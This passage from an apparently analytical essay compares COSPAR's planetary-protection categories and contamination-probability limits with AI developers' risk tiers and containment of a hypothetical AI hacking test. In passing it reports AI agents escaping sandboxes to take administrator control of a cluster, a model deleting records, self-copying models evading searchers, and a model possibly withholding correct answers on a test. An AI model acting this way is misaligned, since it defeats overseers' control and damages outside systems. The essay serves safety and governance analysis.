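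Some preservationists would never let the protection lapse. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* discusses the work of the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, who holds that planets have value in themselves and that people should do them no physical or biological harm. On that view, a 50-year period of protection makes no sense, because no amount of learning would make the harm acceptable. The paper's author, Lukáš Likavčan, rejects the idea that the solar system is an untouched wilderness. He regards conservation as one way among others of shaping it, and prefers pragmatic protocols to absolute rules.

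The dispute has become more practical because some researchers think they could warm Mars. Recent studies suggest that releasing metallic nanoparticles into the atmosphere could raise surface temperatures by at least 30°C within a century. Koeppel and colleagues warn that the planet's ice would begin to melt or vaporize within a few years, destroying the climate record it holds. COSPAR's policy addresses biological contamination but does not explicitly cover deliberate changes to a planet's environment, so they want its panel to draft rules for such changes. They also want space agencies to study the ice before any warming begins.

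This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, applied to a whole planet. Koeppel and colleagues want the research to come before the irreversible step, but they do not oppose settlement for ever. The research may be slow, especially since NASA's Mars Sample Return campaign was cancelled in January 2026. Settlers would want a warmer Mars to stay warm. With publishing an AI model, as with warming Mars, permanence counts against the action only if people might come to regret it, and some people value permanence for its own sake.

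### Which AI failures a developer can undo

Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to AI without much adjustment, because it concerns any decision with an irreversible option and a chance to learn. A developer first needs a list of possible outcomes, sorted by how far the developer could reverse each one. The order below is an inference from how models run and spread, and has no counterpart in COSPAR's policy.

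| Event | What the developer can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses a test | Almost everything, by restarting from a fresh copy | Lost time, and any harm already done outside |
| It offers a model on its own servers | Access, for every user at once | Whatever users have already made with it |
| It publishes the weights | Nothing that it can be sure of | Every copy that somebody has downloaded |
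| A model copies itself outside | Copies that somebody finds and shuts down | Copies that keep running unnoticed |

Pausing a test does little harm, so it is a good response to weak evidence. If OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym run after the June alert, it would have lost some computing time. But a pause cannot restore what a model has already damaged, such as the records that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted. The effects of a test with internet access are therefore harder to undo than those of a test without it, even if both have the same off switch.

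Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while the weights stay with the developer. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can block some requests, add safeguards or withdraw it altogether. This is roughly the situation in the last row of the worked example, where releasing now was the better choice. However, that row assumes the harm is easy to stop. A user who has already obtained working attack code keeps it after the model is withdrawn, and if someone steals the weights, the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy.

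Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over the model. Anyone who downloads them can train away its safeguards and ignore any later warning. The same can happen after a limited release. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network.

A model that copied itself to outside machines would be harder still to deal with. Published weights do nothing until somebody runs them, rather like a dormant spore. A self-copying model would already be running, and might make further copies or evade people looking for it. Defenders could shut down each copy they found, but would have trouble proving they had found them all.

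There is still a serious case for publishing weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, lists the inability to withdraw a model among the distinctive features of open release, and also describes the benefits. Outsiders can examine the model directly, adapt it to uses the developer never considered and run it on data they cannot share. Open release also spreads the power to decide how people use AI beyond a few companies. Permanence is an advantage for a hospital or university that builds on a model, because no company can change the model or take it away.

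They argue that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm a new release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. This resembles Fairén's argument about meteorites. If equally capable weights are already public, withholding another set protects very little. The argument is stronger for AI than for Mars, because a developer can test whether public models are equally capable, while nobody can yet survey Mars for microbes from Earth. But it cannot justify releasing a model well ahead of everything already public, and the model in the hypothetical test is more capable than any the company has released.

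Withholding a model can also do lasting harm. Defenders may miss flaws they could have found with it, and a company that keeps the best system to itself may gain an advantage that others never overcome. These losses should count against delay. Release can also be a way of learning about a model's dangers, since outsiders may find some that the developer's own testers missed.

Hosting the model first provides some of these benefits and lets the developer publish the weights later, whereas published weights cannot be recalled. The main drawback of hosting first is that people who want to study or modify the weights have to wait. A developer could set a time limit on that wait, much as COSPAR does for the protection of Mars. COSPAR's deadline moves back with each launch because all Mars missions share one planet. AI models are separate files, so a developer would not need a rolling deadline,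 and the wait for an older model can end while the company still holds back a newer one. The developer could also name the tests it intends to run before the deadline, so that the delay produces the knowledge that justifies waiting.

Delaying the hypothetical hacking test would do little harm. Checking that the sandboxes are offline might take a few days, and the model's abilities will not change in that time. Because the weights stay on the company's machines, a model that escaped from a sandbox would not automatically have its own weights to copy. That helps, but OpenAI's agents started in sandboxes and gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, so the company running the test should check the sandboxes' connection to the model as carefully as their connection to the internet.

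## Assigning a risk category before the work begins

Someone has to decide how strict a spacecraft's precautions should be before engineers can plan them. Planners can rarely wait for evidence from the destination, because collecting it is usually the purpose of the mission. COSPAR therefore asks scientific advisers to assign each mission a category in advance, and that category determines the mission's duties.

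### The five categories

| Category | Missions | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body that could reveal little about the origin of life | A probe to Io, a moon of Jupiter | Almost none |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest that spacecraft have only a remote chance of contaminating | A Venus probe or a lunar orbiter | A short plan and reports |
| IIa | Moon landings away from the poles and permanently shadowed areas | A lander near the lunar equator | Category II paperwork and a list of exhaust products and other volatile organic material |
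| IIb | Moon landings near the poles or in permanently shadowed areas | A lander looking for polar ice | Category II paperwork and a full list of organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of a body that spacecraft have a significant chance of contaminating | A Mars orbiter | Fuller paperwork, cleanroom assembly and a controlled trajectory |
| IVa | Mars landers that are not looking for living organisms | A weather station | Category III duties, with a count of the microbes aboard and a limit on them |
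| IVb | Mars landers that are looking for living organisms | A lander that tests soil for life | As IVa, with a much stricter limit |
| IVc | Missions that enter a Special Region of Mars | A drill into damp soil | As IVa, with a much stricter limit |
| V, unrestricted | Sample returns from bodies that scientists agree have no native life | Rock from the Moon | Those of the outbound trip only |
| V, restricted | All other sample returns | Rock from Mars | Those of the outbound trip, and containment of the samples |

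A mission's category for the outbound trip depends on how much its target could reveal about the origin of life and how easily a spacecraft could spoil that evidence. Venus interests scientists, but its clouds are far drier and more acidic than any known Earth organism can tolerate, according to a COSPAR briefing (2025). It therefore stays in Category II. COSPAR calls a chance of contamination "remote" if a body has nowhere for Earth organisms to multiply, or if they are very unlikely to reach such a place.

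Category II mostly requires paperwork: the team records where the spacecraft might crash and reports at the end of the mission where it ended up. Category III adds physical precautions, such as aiming the launch so that the spent rocket doesn't hit the planet. In Category IV, the team also calculates the probability of contamination and may have to sterilize the parts that touch the ground, then keep them under a protective cover called a bioshield.

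Every sample-return mission is assigned Category V in addition to its outbound category. The rules for this category protect the Moon as well as Earth, because COSPAR wants people to be able to travel freely between them.

### Same planet, different category

Mars appears in Categories III, IV and V because the category depends on the type of mission as well as the destination. An orbiter is not meant to touch the surface, so it is in Category III. A lander with a weather station is in Category IVa. Adding an instrument that looks for living organisms moves it to IVb because a few microbes from Earth could produce a false discovery, even though the instrument itself does no harm to Mars. A rover that lands on dry ground and then drives into a Special Region belongs in IVc.

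The route can also change the category. The United Arab Emirates plans to launch a spacecraft in 2028 that will fly past six asteroids and land on a seventh. Most asteroid missions are in Category I or II, but this one will use the gravity of Mars to change its speed, and a mistake could send it into the planet. COSPAR's panel approved Category III for it in April 2025.

### Icy worlds start in the strict categories

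Scientists know little about what lies beneath the surface of most icy worlds, so as a precaution, the 2026 policy begins every flyby or orbiter in Category III and every lander in Category IV. To move down to Category II, a team must show that the chance of any part of its spacecraft reaching a place warmer than −28°C within COSPAR's 1,000-year period is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation must include crashes on neighbouring moons, assume the worst angle and speed of impact, and estimate how long the ice would take to carry debris down to a warmer layer.

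Some mission teams can make this case. For Jupiter's moon Ganymede, which JUICE will study most closely, researchers calculated that debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice that warm. NASA's Dragonfly, due to leave for Saturn's moon Titan in 2028, is in Category II although it will land. Its team calculated that microbes, even if they survived the trip, would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching Titan's underground ocean. COSPAR expects the case to be very difficult to make for Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, because both may have water close to the surface.

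A mission's category reflects the hazard before any precautions reduce it, so a team cannot reach Category II by promising to clean its spacecraft well. The calculation counts any part of the spacecraft, whether or not it carries anything alive. Cleanliness matters only at the next step, when a mission that remains in Category III or IV must show that living organisms are unlikely to get through.

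The new default shifted the burden of proof for most of the 27 icy worlds that COSPAR lists. Previously, only Europa and Enceladus were in Categories III and IV. Twenty others were in Category II, and the remaining five, including Titan and Pluto, were provisionally in Category II, pending further analysis.

### Six questions about a sample

A different rule applies to samples from icy worlds and from small bodies such as asteroids. Advisers answer six questions from a 1998 report by the US National Research Council. Each asks whether most of the scientific evidence supports a particular reason for thinking the sample is harmless. The sample needs containment only if every answer is "no" or "uncertain".

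The rule is stricter than it sounds, because each reason is supposed to be sufficient by itself. Life as scientists know it needs water, energy and organic material, so a body that has always lacked any one of them should have no life. Enough heat or radiation would have killed anything that lived there. If similar material already falls to Earth naturally, a spacecraft that brings a little more adds almost no risk.

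Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons, is an example of how one answer can decide the risk category. The first five answers in this table are illustrative, and the sixth comes from studies by the European, Japanese and US space agencies.

| Does most of the evidence indicate that... | Answer for Phobos | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| there was never liquid water? | Uncertain | Scientists disagree about how Phobos formed |
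| there was never a source of energy that life could use? | Uncertain | This also depends on how it formed |
| there was never enough organic matter, or the ingredients for it? | Uncertain | Phobos may resemble carbon-rich asteroids |
| temperatures passed 160°C after any water disappeared? | Uncertain | A giant impact would have produced such heat, but Phobos may be a captured asteroid |
| there was enough radiation to sterilize it? | Uncertain | Material from Mars may have arrived recently or been shielded |
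| similar material already reaches Earth naturally? | Yes | Meteorites from Mars land on Earth |

The agencies worried mainly about Martian microbes that impacts might have thrown onto Phobos. They found that a mission could keep the chance of microbes in a sample below one in a million, for example by digging no deeper than 5 centimetres for a 100-gram sample. Martian meteorites that reached Earth in the past million years were at least 1,000 times more likely to carry microbes than such a sample. After an independent review, COSPAR put Japan's Martian Moons eXploration mission in Category III for the outbound trip and classified its return as unrestricted.

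COSPAR doesn't apply the six questions to Mars and treats every Martian sample as restricted, even though rock from Mars might also get a "yes" to the sixth question by the same reasoning. One possible justification is that a rover can choose sheltered material and seal it immediately, whereas a meteorite has survived a violent impact and a long journey through space.

Both rules require caution when the risk is unknown, but they differ in how much evidence is needed to relax it. A mission to an icy world must show that the probability of contamination is below 1 in 10,000. A returned sample can be released if most of the evidence supports a "yes" to any one of six questions, which is a looser standard even though the safety of Earth is at stake. Because one mistaken "yes" is enough to release a dangerous sample, the rule depends on advisers answering "uncertain" whenever they are unsure.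 If the correct answer to every question were "no" or "uncertain", and advisers had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each, they would release the sample with probability 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent.

### Why the trigger changed from water to temperature

COSPAR revises categories as scientists learn more. Until 2026, it was concerned about Europa and Enceladus only where a spacecraft might reach liquid water. This criterion was too broad because some very salty water stays liquid below −40°C but holds too little usable water for any known organism. It was also too narrow because microbes on Earth live in relatively warm ice without any detectable body of liquid. According to COSPAR's briefing, the water inside Titan is at about −100°C, so an ocean that once looked like an obvious concern may be far too cold for life from Earth.

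The new trigger is −28°C. COSPAR also has a limit for water activity, a measure of how much water is available to organisms, but ice at −28°C is well above it. Temperature alone therefore decides the question for an icy world.

The temperature limit depends on judgement as well as measurement. In 2006, the coldest temperature at which scientists had recorded an organism multiplying was −15°C, and an expert group set the limit at −20°C to leave a margin. By 2015 the record had fallen to −18°C, but the proposed limit was −28°C because the later experts wanted a wider margin. COSPAR had −28°C in its policy by 2021, and the 2026 version made it the trigger for icy worlds.

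New rules do not apply to missions that are already on their way or at an advanced stage of development. Sample returns are an exception. If new evidence changes a return from unrestricted to restricted, and the team can't be sure of bringing the sample home safely, COSPAR says the team should abandon the sample. A spacecraft that has already collected it should not return to Earth or the Moon.

### How AI developers set their tiers

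AI developers also sort risks into tiers. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels originally described both models and the safeguards they needed. In 2024 the company limited the term to the safeguards a model would need after crossing a capability threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

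The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. It reasons that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't honor, but says the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its competitors react.

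Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels mainly as names for safeguards it already has in place. It found lists of required controls too rigid for future models and now asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. COSPAR similarly requires teams to argue their case for missions to icy worlds, but it specifies which category applies if the argument fails. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent default for the whole industry.

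Version 3.4 has four thresholds, none of them specifically about hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that can automate research or greatly speed it up. The remaining threshold is closest to a COSPAR category because it combines ability with access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive people.

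OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, includes a tier for hacking. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether to accept the recommendation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

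Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on what a model can do. The September 2025 version defines "Critical Capability Levels" in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

### Testing comes before the tier

Tiers based on measured ability are circular in the way Babcock and colleagues described, because the company has to run the hacking test to find out whether the test needed strict containment. COSPAR avoids this problem for Mars by putting landers in Category IV without first needing to know whether Mars has life.

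On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The company ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had therefore been testing a Critical model while still deciding whether to classify it as one.

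OpenAI took precautions before it had the final result. In August it expanded its monitoring, which Constantin reports added about 20 per cent to computing costs. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. These steps eased the problem, but OpenAI could take them only because it already had some evidence to act on.

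Rules about release can't solve it either, because testing comes before release. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause protects the public from the models it holds back, but does not by itself make the company's internal tests safer.

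Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, so that tests would flag a model before it reached a dangerous threshold. Effective compute measures training by both the computing power used and how efficiently the developer uses it. In 2024 the company dropped the fixed number because the science of testing was not mature enough to support it. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

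A developer can also assign a tier from a forecast. Based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, not the direction of the company's research. A forecast lets precautions begin before a dangerous model exists, but a bad forecast could trigger them too late or unnecessarily.

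Anthropic has also used something close to COSPAR's default. When it became hard to rule out that a new model had crossed an earlier research threshold, the company promised, without waiting for proof, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI has since moved towards rules based on activity. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without internet access, automatically stops work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These controls depend on what the company is doing with a model, so nobody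 has to measure the model's ability first.

### Categories for two AI tests

The hypothetical hacking test can have two labels, as a sample-return mission does. One describes how easily the testers could spoil the result, and the other what the model could do to the outside world. The assignments below extrapolate from COSPAR's categories. For comparison, suppose the company also gives the model a test of 1,000 questions about computer networks. The model has no tools, and a program checks its written answers against the correct ones.

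| Test | Risk of spoiling the result | Risk to the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test in a sandbox | High, like Category IVb | Restricted, like Category V for Mars |
| Plain question-answering test | High, like Category IVb | Unrestricted, like Category V for the Moon |

Both tests need material that was not in the model's training data. If the answers to the 1,000 questions were in that data, the model's score would be as misleading as a high score on leaked hacking tasks. The company should therefore keep a record of the training data, much as a mission lists the organic materials aboard. A single scale from harmless to dangerous would hide this need, because it would probably rank the question-answering test as harmless and requiring no precautions.

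To categorize the risk to the outside world, the company could follow COSPAR's rule for samples and ask questions where a single "yes" might justify an unrestricted test. It seems reasonable to ask whether the model can only return text that nobody will run as a program, and whether equally capable models without safeguards have already been widely available. The question-answering test is unrestricted because the answer to the first question is "yes". The hacking test is restricted because the answer to the first is "no" and the answer to the second is at best uncertain, since nobody has yet measured the model against other developers' models.

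The risk category should not depend on a third question about whether the sandbox is sealed. COSPAR's six questions are about the body and its history, not the quality of the return capsule. Before its agents escaped, OpenAI would have said in good faith that its sandbox was sealed. If a promise of good containment could move a test into the unrestricted category, the company might never check the containment.

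Even after considering activity and access, the company still needs to estimate the model's ability. The answer to the second question depends directly on this estimate, and so does the strength of the sandbox needed for a restricted test. Suppose the company's previous model captured 60 per cent of the flags, and its researchers expect the new one to capture between 65 and 90 per cent. They should prepare for 90 per cent, just as missions to icy worlds assume the worst angle and speed of impact. Even that figure would be an imperfect guide, since a score on set tasks does not measure how well a model can break out of a sandbox.

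The company could narrow the estimate by running the question-answering test first. COSPAR similarly recommends that robots examine an unstudied site on Mars before astronauts enter it. But a low score would be only weak evidence of safety, because the test measures knowledge of networks and not whether a model would keep attacking them for 30 hours. A model might also withhold correct answers.

Starting every test in the restricted category would create a lot of work, because an AI developer may run thousands of tests in a day, while space agencies launch only a few planetary missions a year. Researchers who had to justify each test would have a strong reason to look for shortcuts. Software could instead assign most categories based on the permissions a test requests. A run with no tools would be unrestricted, and any run that lets the model execute programs would be restricted unless someone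 successfully argued for a change.

The assignment should also expire when the model or its access changes. Otherwise testers may rely on an outdated judgement, as AISI did. If the company adds web search to its question-answering test, the test becomes restricted because the model can do more than return text. If early runs of the hacking test show that the model is much stronger than expected, the company should stop until it has containment suited to the stronger model, just as COSPAR would have a mission abandon its sample.

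## Setting a limit on the chance of contamination and showing it is met

A mission's category determines which precautions its team must take, but some risk remains however well the team carries them out. COSPAR therefore also sets limits on the probability of contamination, which is the calculated chance that a mission introduces Earth life to a place where it could multiply.

### The limits

| What the limit covers | Highest chance allowed | Period |
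|---|---|---|
| Contamination of a planet or moon, unless another figure applies | 1 in 1,000 | Its period of biological exploration |
| One mission putting a living organism into ice warmer than −28°C on an icy world | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
| A Mars orbiter or flyby hitting Mars | 1 in 100, then 1 in 20 | The first 20 years after launch, then years 20 to 50 |
| A launch vehicle hitting Mars | 1 in 10,000 | 50 years after launch |

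Mars landers are missing from the table because they currently have to meet a limit on the number of spores aboard. COSPAR derived that limit from earlier probability calculations.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to all missions to a planet combined. A mission with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the planet uses a tenth of that limit. The chance that at least one of ten such missions contaminates it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, almost exactly 1 in 1,000, so ten missions use up the whole limit.

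According to the National Academies, different countries received shares of this budget when COSPAR adopted it in 1969. The current policy sets no shares, and because the period for Mars restarts with every launch, it is also unclear which missions to add together. *Rethinking planetary protection* treats 1 in 1,000 as the limit for each Mars mission, which would let ten missions reach a combined chance of about 1 per cent. COSPAR's wording refers to the planet, so the stricter reading, in which all missions share one limit, seems right.

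The limits for Mars orbiters are higher, but they apply to crashes, which are only one step towards contamination. Together they allow about a 6 per cent chance of a crash within 50 years. Microbes would also have to survive the crash, reach a habitable spot and grow there. If those later steps have a combined chance below about 1 in 600, the overall chance of contamination stays under 1 in 10,000. A team that can't meet the crash limits may instead make its orbiter as clean as a lander.

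### Multiplying the steps

Mission teams have usually calculated the probability of contamination with the Coleman–Sagan formula, which Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman developed in the 1960s. It starts with the number of organisms on the spacecraft and multiplies by the share that gets through each later stage. The National Research Council's *Binary Decision Trees* (2012) gives this version for icy worlds:

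N = N₀ × F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅ × F₆ × F₇

The table works through it for a lander on Europa, with invented values.

| Term | Meaning | Value | Organisms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₀ | Living cells before launch, as counted by growing them in a laboratory | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| F₁ | Total cells for each one that grows in the laboratory | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| F₂ | Share left after cleaning and sterilization | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
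| F₃ | Share that survives the journey | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| F₄ | Share that survives the radiation near Europa | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| F₅ | Chance of landing at an active site, where surface material can move down to the ocean | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| F₆ | Share that becomes buried | 1 in 2 | 0.0005 |
| F₇ | Chance that a buried organism survives and multiplies | 1 in 10 | 0.00005 |

The result is the average number of organisms that would grow on Europa per mission. A number this small is almost the same as the chance that at least one grows. The lander has a 5 in 100,000 chance of contaminating Europa, which is half the limit.

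Real calculations have produced similar figures. A US report from 2000 estimated the chance of contamination separately for four groups of microbes with different resistance to radiation, for a total of 3.8 in 100,000. *Rethinking planetary protection* gives an estimate of 2.25 in 100,000 for NASA's Europa Clipper spacecraft.

### Why a US committee rejected the formula

In 2012, the National Research Council's committee recommended against using the formula unless scientists know the value and variability of every factor and can show that the factors are independent. The committee thought scientists could estimate only one factor with any confidence, the chance of landing at an active site.

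Even the starting number of microbes is doubtful, because microbiologists have grown less than 1 per cent of the kinds of single-celled organisms found in nature, so a laboratory count misses most of what may be aboard. The committee warned that if this number were wrong by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000, the result would be wrong by the same factor. The other factors are no easier to estimate. If 1 in 1,000 microbes survived the radiation in the example, instead of 1 in 100,000, the lander would exceed the limit by a factor of 50.

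This difficulty had already arisen for Mars, where estimates of the chance that an Earth microbe would grow varied by a factor of as much as ten billion between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Academies. In 1984 COSPAR replaced probability calculations with mission categories as the basis of its policy.

The formula also counts some deaths twice, because it treats survival during the journey and survival near Europa as independent. Radiation and vacuum during the journey kill the most delicate microbes, many of which would have died near Europa anyway. The survivors are tougher than average, so a larger share of them will withstand Europa's radiation. If 1 in 10,000 of them survived it in the example, the result would be 5 in 10,000, or five times the limit.

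Organisms on one spacecraft also share its landing site. Suppose 100 of them are still alive on arrival, and the chance of landing at an active site is 1 in 100. On average, 99 missions in 100 deliver no organisms to an active site, and the other delivers all 100. That averages one organism per mission, but the chance that a mission contaminates an active site is at most 1 in 100.

The committee proposed replacing the formula with seven yes-or-no questions, which Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues (2019), in *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest*, list in full. In shortened form, they ask whether current data indicate that:

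1. the destination has no liquid water;
2. it lacks a chemical element that Earth life needs;
3. its physical conditions are too extreme for any known Earth life;
4. it has no accessible source of chemical energy;
5. the spacecraft has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of touching a habitable environment within 1,000 years;
6. it lacks the complex nutrients that microbes damaged by the journey would need;
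7. five hours at 60°C would kill every kind of microbe aboard that could grow there.

A "yes" to any of the first six questions frees the mission from strict precautions. If only the last answer is "yes", engineers must heat the spacecraft's sealed components. If every answer is "no", they must sterilize the spacecraft much more thoroughly or cancel the mission. The committee concluded that only Europa, Enceladus and Neptune's moon Triton were of special concern, according to a summary from the National Academies.

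This approach stops errors from multiplying but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Scientists still have to decide when the data are good enough for a "yes", and the fifth question needs its own probability calculation.

COSPAR kept its probability limit for icy worlds. It does not explain why in its policy, but it seems from the 2026 rules to have accepted part of the criticism. Teams leave the survival of microbes out of the calculation that decides a mission's category, and must estimate it only if the mission stays in a strict category. COSPAR tells them to use conservative values in that estimate for anything poorly known. With probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, engineers can also compare the benefit of a cleaner spacecraft with that of a safer route, and agencies can add up the risk from several missions.

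### Mars returns to probabilities

In 2026 both COSPAR and NASA moved back towards using calculated probabilities for Mars. Cowing reports that COSPAR's panel endorsed a proposal on 29 September that would let mission teams either follow the existing rules or model how contamination might happen on their particular mission and show that its probability is no more than 1 in 10,000 over 50 years.

In his directive to NASA, which Cowing republished, Isaacman orders an immediate return to a baseline limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission while the agency reviews its rules. Missions looking for life in target regions will keep their existing requirements. Isaacman also writes that NASA wants to "further reduce this threshold". Read literally, that would make the limit stricter, which seems to conflict with his complaint that the present rules are too conservative.

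NASA had already begun to recruit outside experts to update the inputs. *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) reproduced the agency's call for applicants in August. NASA asked the team to review the chances that microbes would escape from a spacecraft, survive on Mars and grow there, and to judge the effectiveness of the cleaning methods inherited from Viking. *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) reported that the eight outside members met NASA staff in Cleveland in the autumn. NASA said in October that the team would report to the administrator within weeks and that the findings would become public after approval. The findings do not appear to have been published by early December.

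One new study does provide numbers (abstract republished in Cowing, 2026, *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface*). The researchers modelled a landing that throws 100 living spores 100 metres into the air, and calculated the chance that a later sample of about 2 square centimetres would contain a spore.

| Wind | Distance from the landing | Chance of finding a spore in one sample |
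|---|---|---|
| None | Within 10 metres | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 20 metres downwind | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 500 metres downwind | 5 in 100 million |
| 10 metres per second | 7,000 metres downwind | About 1 in a billion or less |

The model's assumption that every spore stays alive is cautious, since sunlight on Mars would probably kill many of them. Its quantities are less cautious, because COSPAR lets an ordinary lander carry far more than 100 spores and a rover may take many samples. If a landing released 10,000 spores in the same pattern, each chance in the table would be about 100 times higher. The results are good evidence that a rover can avoid false positives by driving away from its landing site, ideally not downwind. But they don't show how likely a spore is to grow, the step scientists have found hardest to estimate.

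### Where 1 in 10,000 came from

Isaacman's directive says COSPAR's original threshold "was simply based on the limits of dry-heat sterilization technology". Papers from the 1960s give a different account.

COSPAR set the limit at 1 in 10,000 after a study group met in Florence in May 1964. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) write in *Contamination of Mars* that each member present gave a best estimate for every number in Sagan and Coleman's equations. The group then calculated the resulting limits and discussed them until it agreed on one. The starting point was a goal Sagan and Coleman had chosen, a 99.9 per cent chance that Mars would stay clean until scientists had finished a large programme of experiments.

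*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, based on comments at a NASA meeting in December 1965, sets out Sagan and Coleman's inputs. They wanted 1,200 successful experiments. Each lander would carry 20, of which about one in ten would succeed, and a lander had a 90 per cent chance of working after touchdown. That gives 1.8 successes per landing, so the programme would need about 670 landings. They split the acceptable 1 in 1,000 risk equally between landers and other spacecraft, and put the chance that a microbe on the surface would grow and spread at 1 in 100. The limit for each lander follows:

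0.0005 ÷ (670 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00007

This is 0.7 in 10,000. Sagan and Coleman had published a figure of 2 in 10,000, and COSPAR's limit lies between the two.

Engineers brought dry heat into the calculation later, when they worked out how long to bake a lander to meet the limit. The *Critique* complained that COSPAR had adopted a number without considering how anyone would meet it, which is almost the opposite of what the directive says. The members may still have had the available technology in mind when they made their estimates, but neither paper describes it as the basis for the limit.

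Because the limit came from a chosen level of risk and a forecast of future missions, new evidence about those inputs is a better reason to change it than improvements on the old ovens. The *Critique* had such a reason in 1965, because the forecast of 670 Mars landings was unrealistic. With 30 landers, the same method would have allowed a limit nearly 20 times looser.

Isaacman's "original" limit also differs from COSPAR's 1964 limit in the event it covers. The 1964 rule limited the chance that a lander carried even one living organism, whereas the directive limits the chance that organisms reach Mars and can grow there. Under the assumption of the time that 1 in 100 organisms would grow, the 1964 rule kept the chance of contamination to about 1 in a million per lander, so the directive's baseline is about 100 times looser. Scientists now think growth on Mars is much less likely, so a looser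 limit on organisms aboard may be reasonable, but it does not restore the old rule.

### A limit for the hacking test

No COSPAR limit applies to AI, so the rest of this section applies the method by analogy. Suppose the company running the hypothetical hacking test borrows the 1 in 10,000 figure as its limit on the chance of a breach in each run. A breach means the model acts on a computer outside the test.

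As a rough guide to the rate, Anthropic's July review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000, which is less than half the limit. If the runs were independent, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000.

Yet the hypothetical test has 10,000 runs. At Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

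If each run of an untested AI system had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a containment failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent runs would be 63 per cent. A limit per run therefore gives little protection unless the company also limits the number of runs. COSPAR can set limits per mission because agencies launch so few missions.

The company could instead limit the chance of a breach to 1 in 1,000 for the whole test. The chance of a breach in each run could then be no more than about 1 in 10 million.

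Counting clean runs is an impractical way to show this. If the breach rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, this chance must fall to 5 per cent, which takes about 3/*p* runs. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, it would need about 30 million, which is 3,000 times as many runs as the test itself.

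Trial runs with the new model would also risk causing the breaches whose rate the company is trying to measure. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a trial of 30,000 runs would cause three breaches on average. Using an older model would be safer, but would show only that the sandbox can hold a weaker model. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts doesn't provide the missing evidence, because most of them reveal little about a hacking test with the safeguards off.

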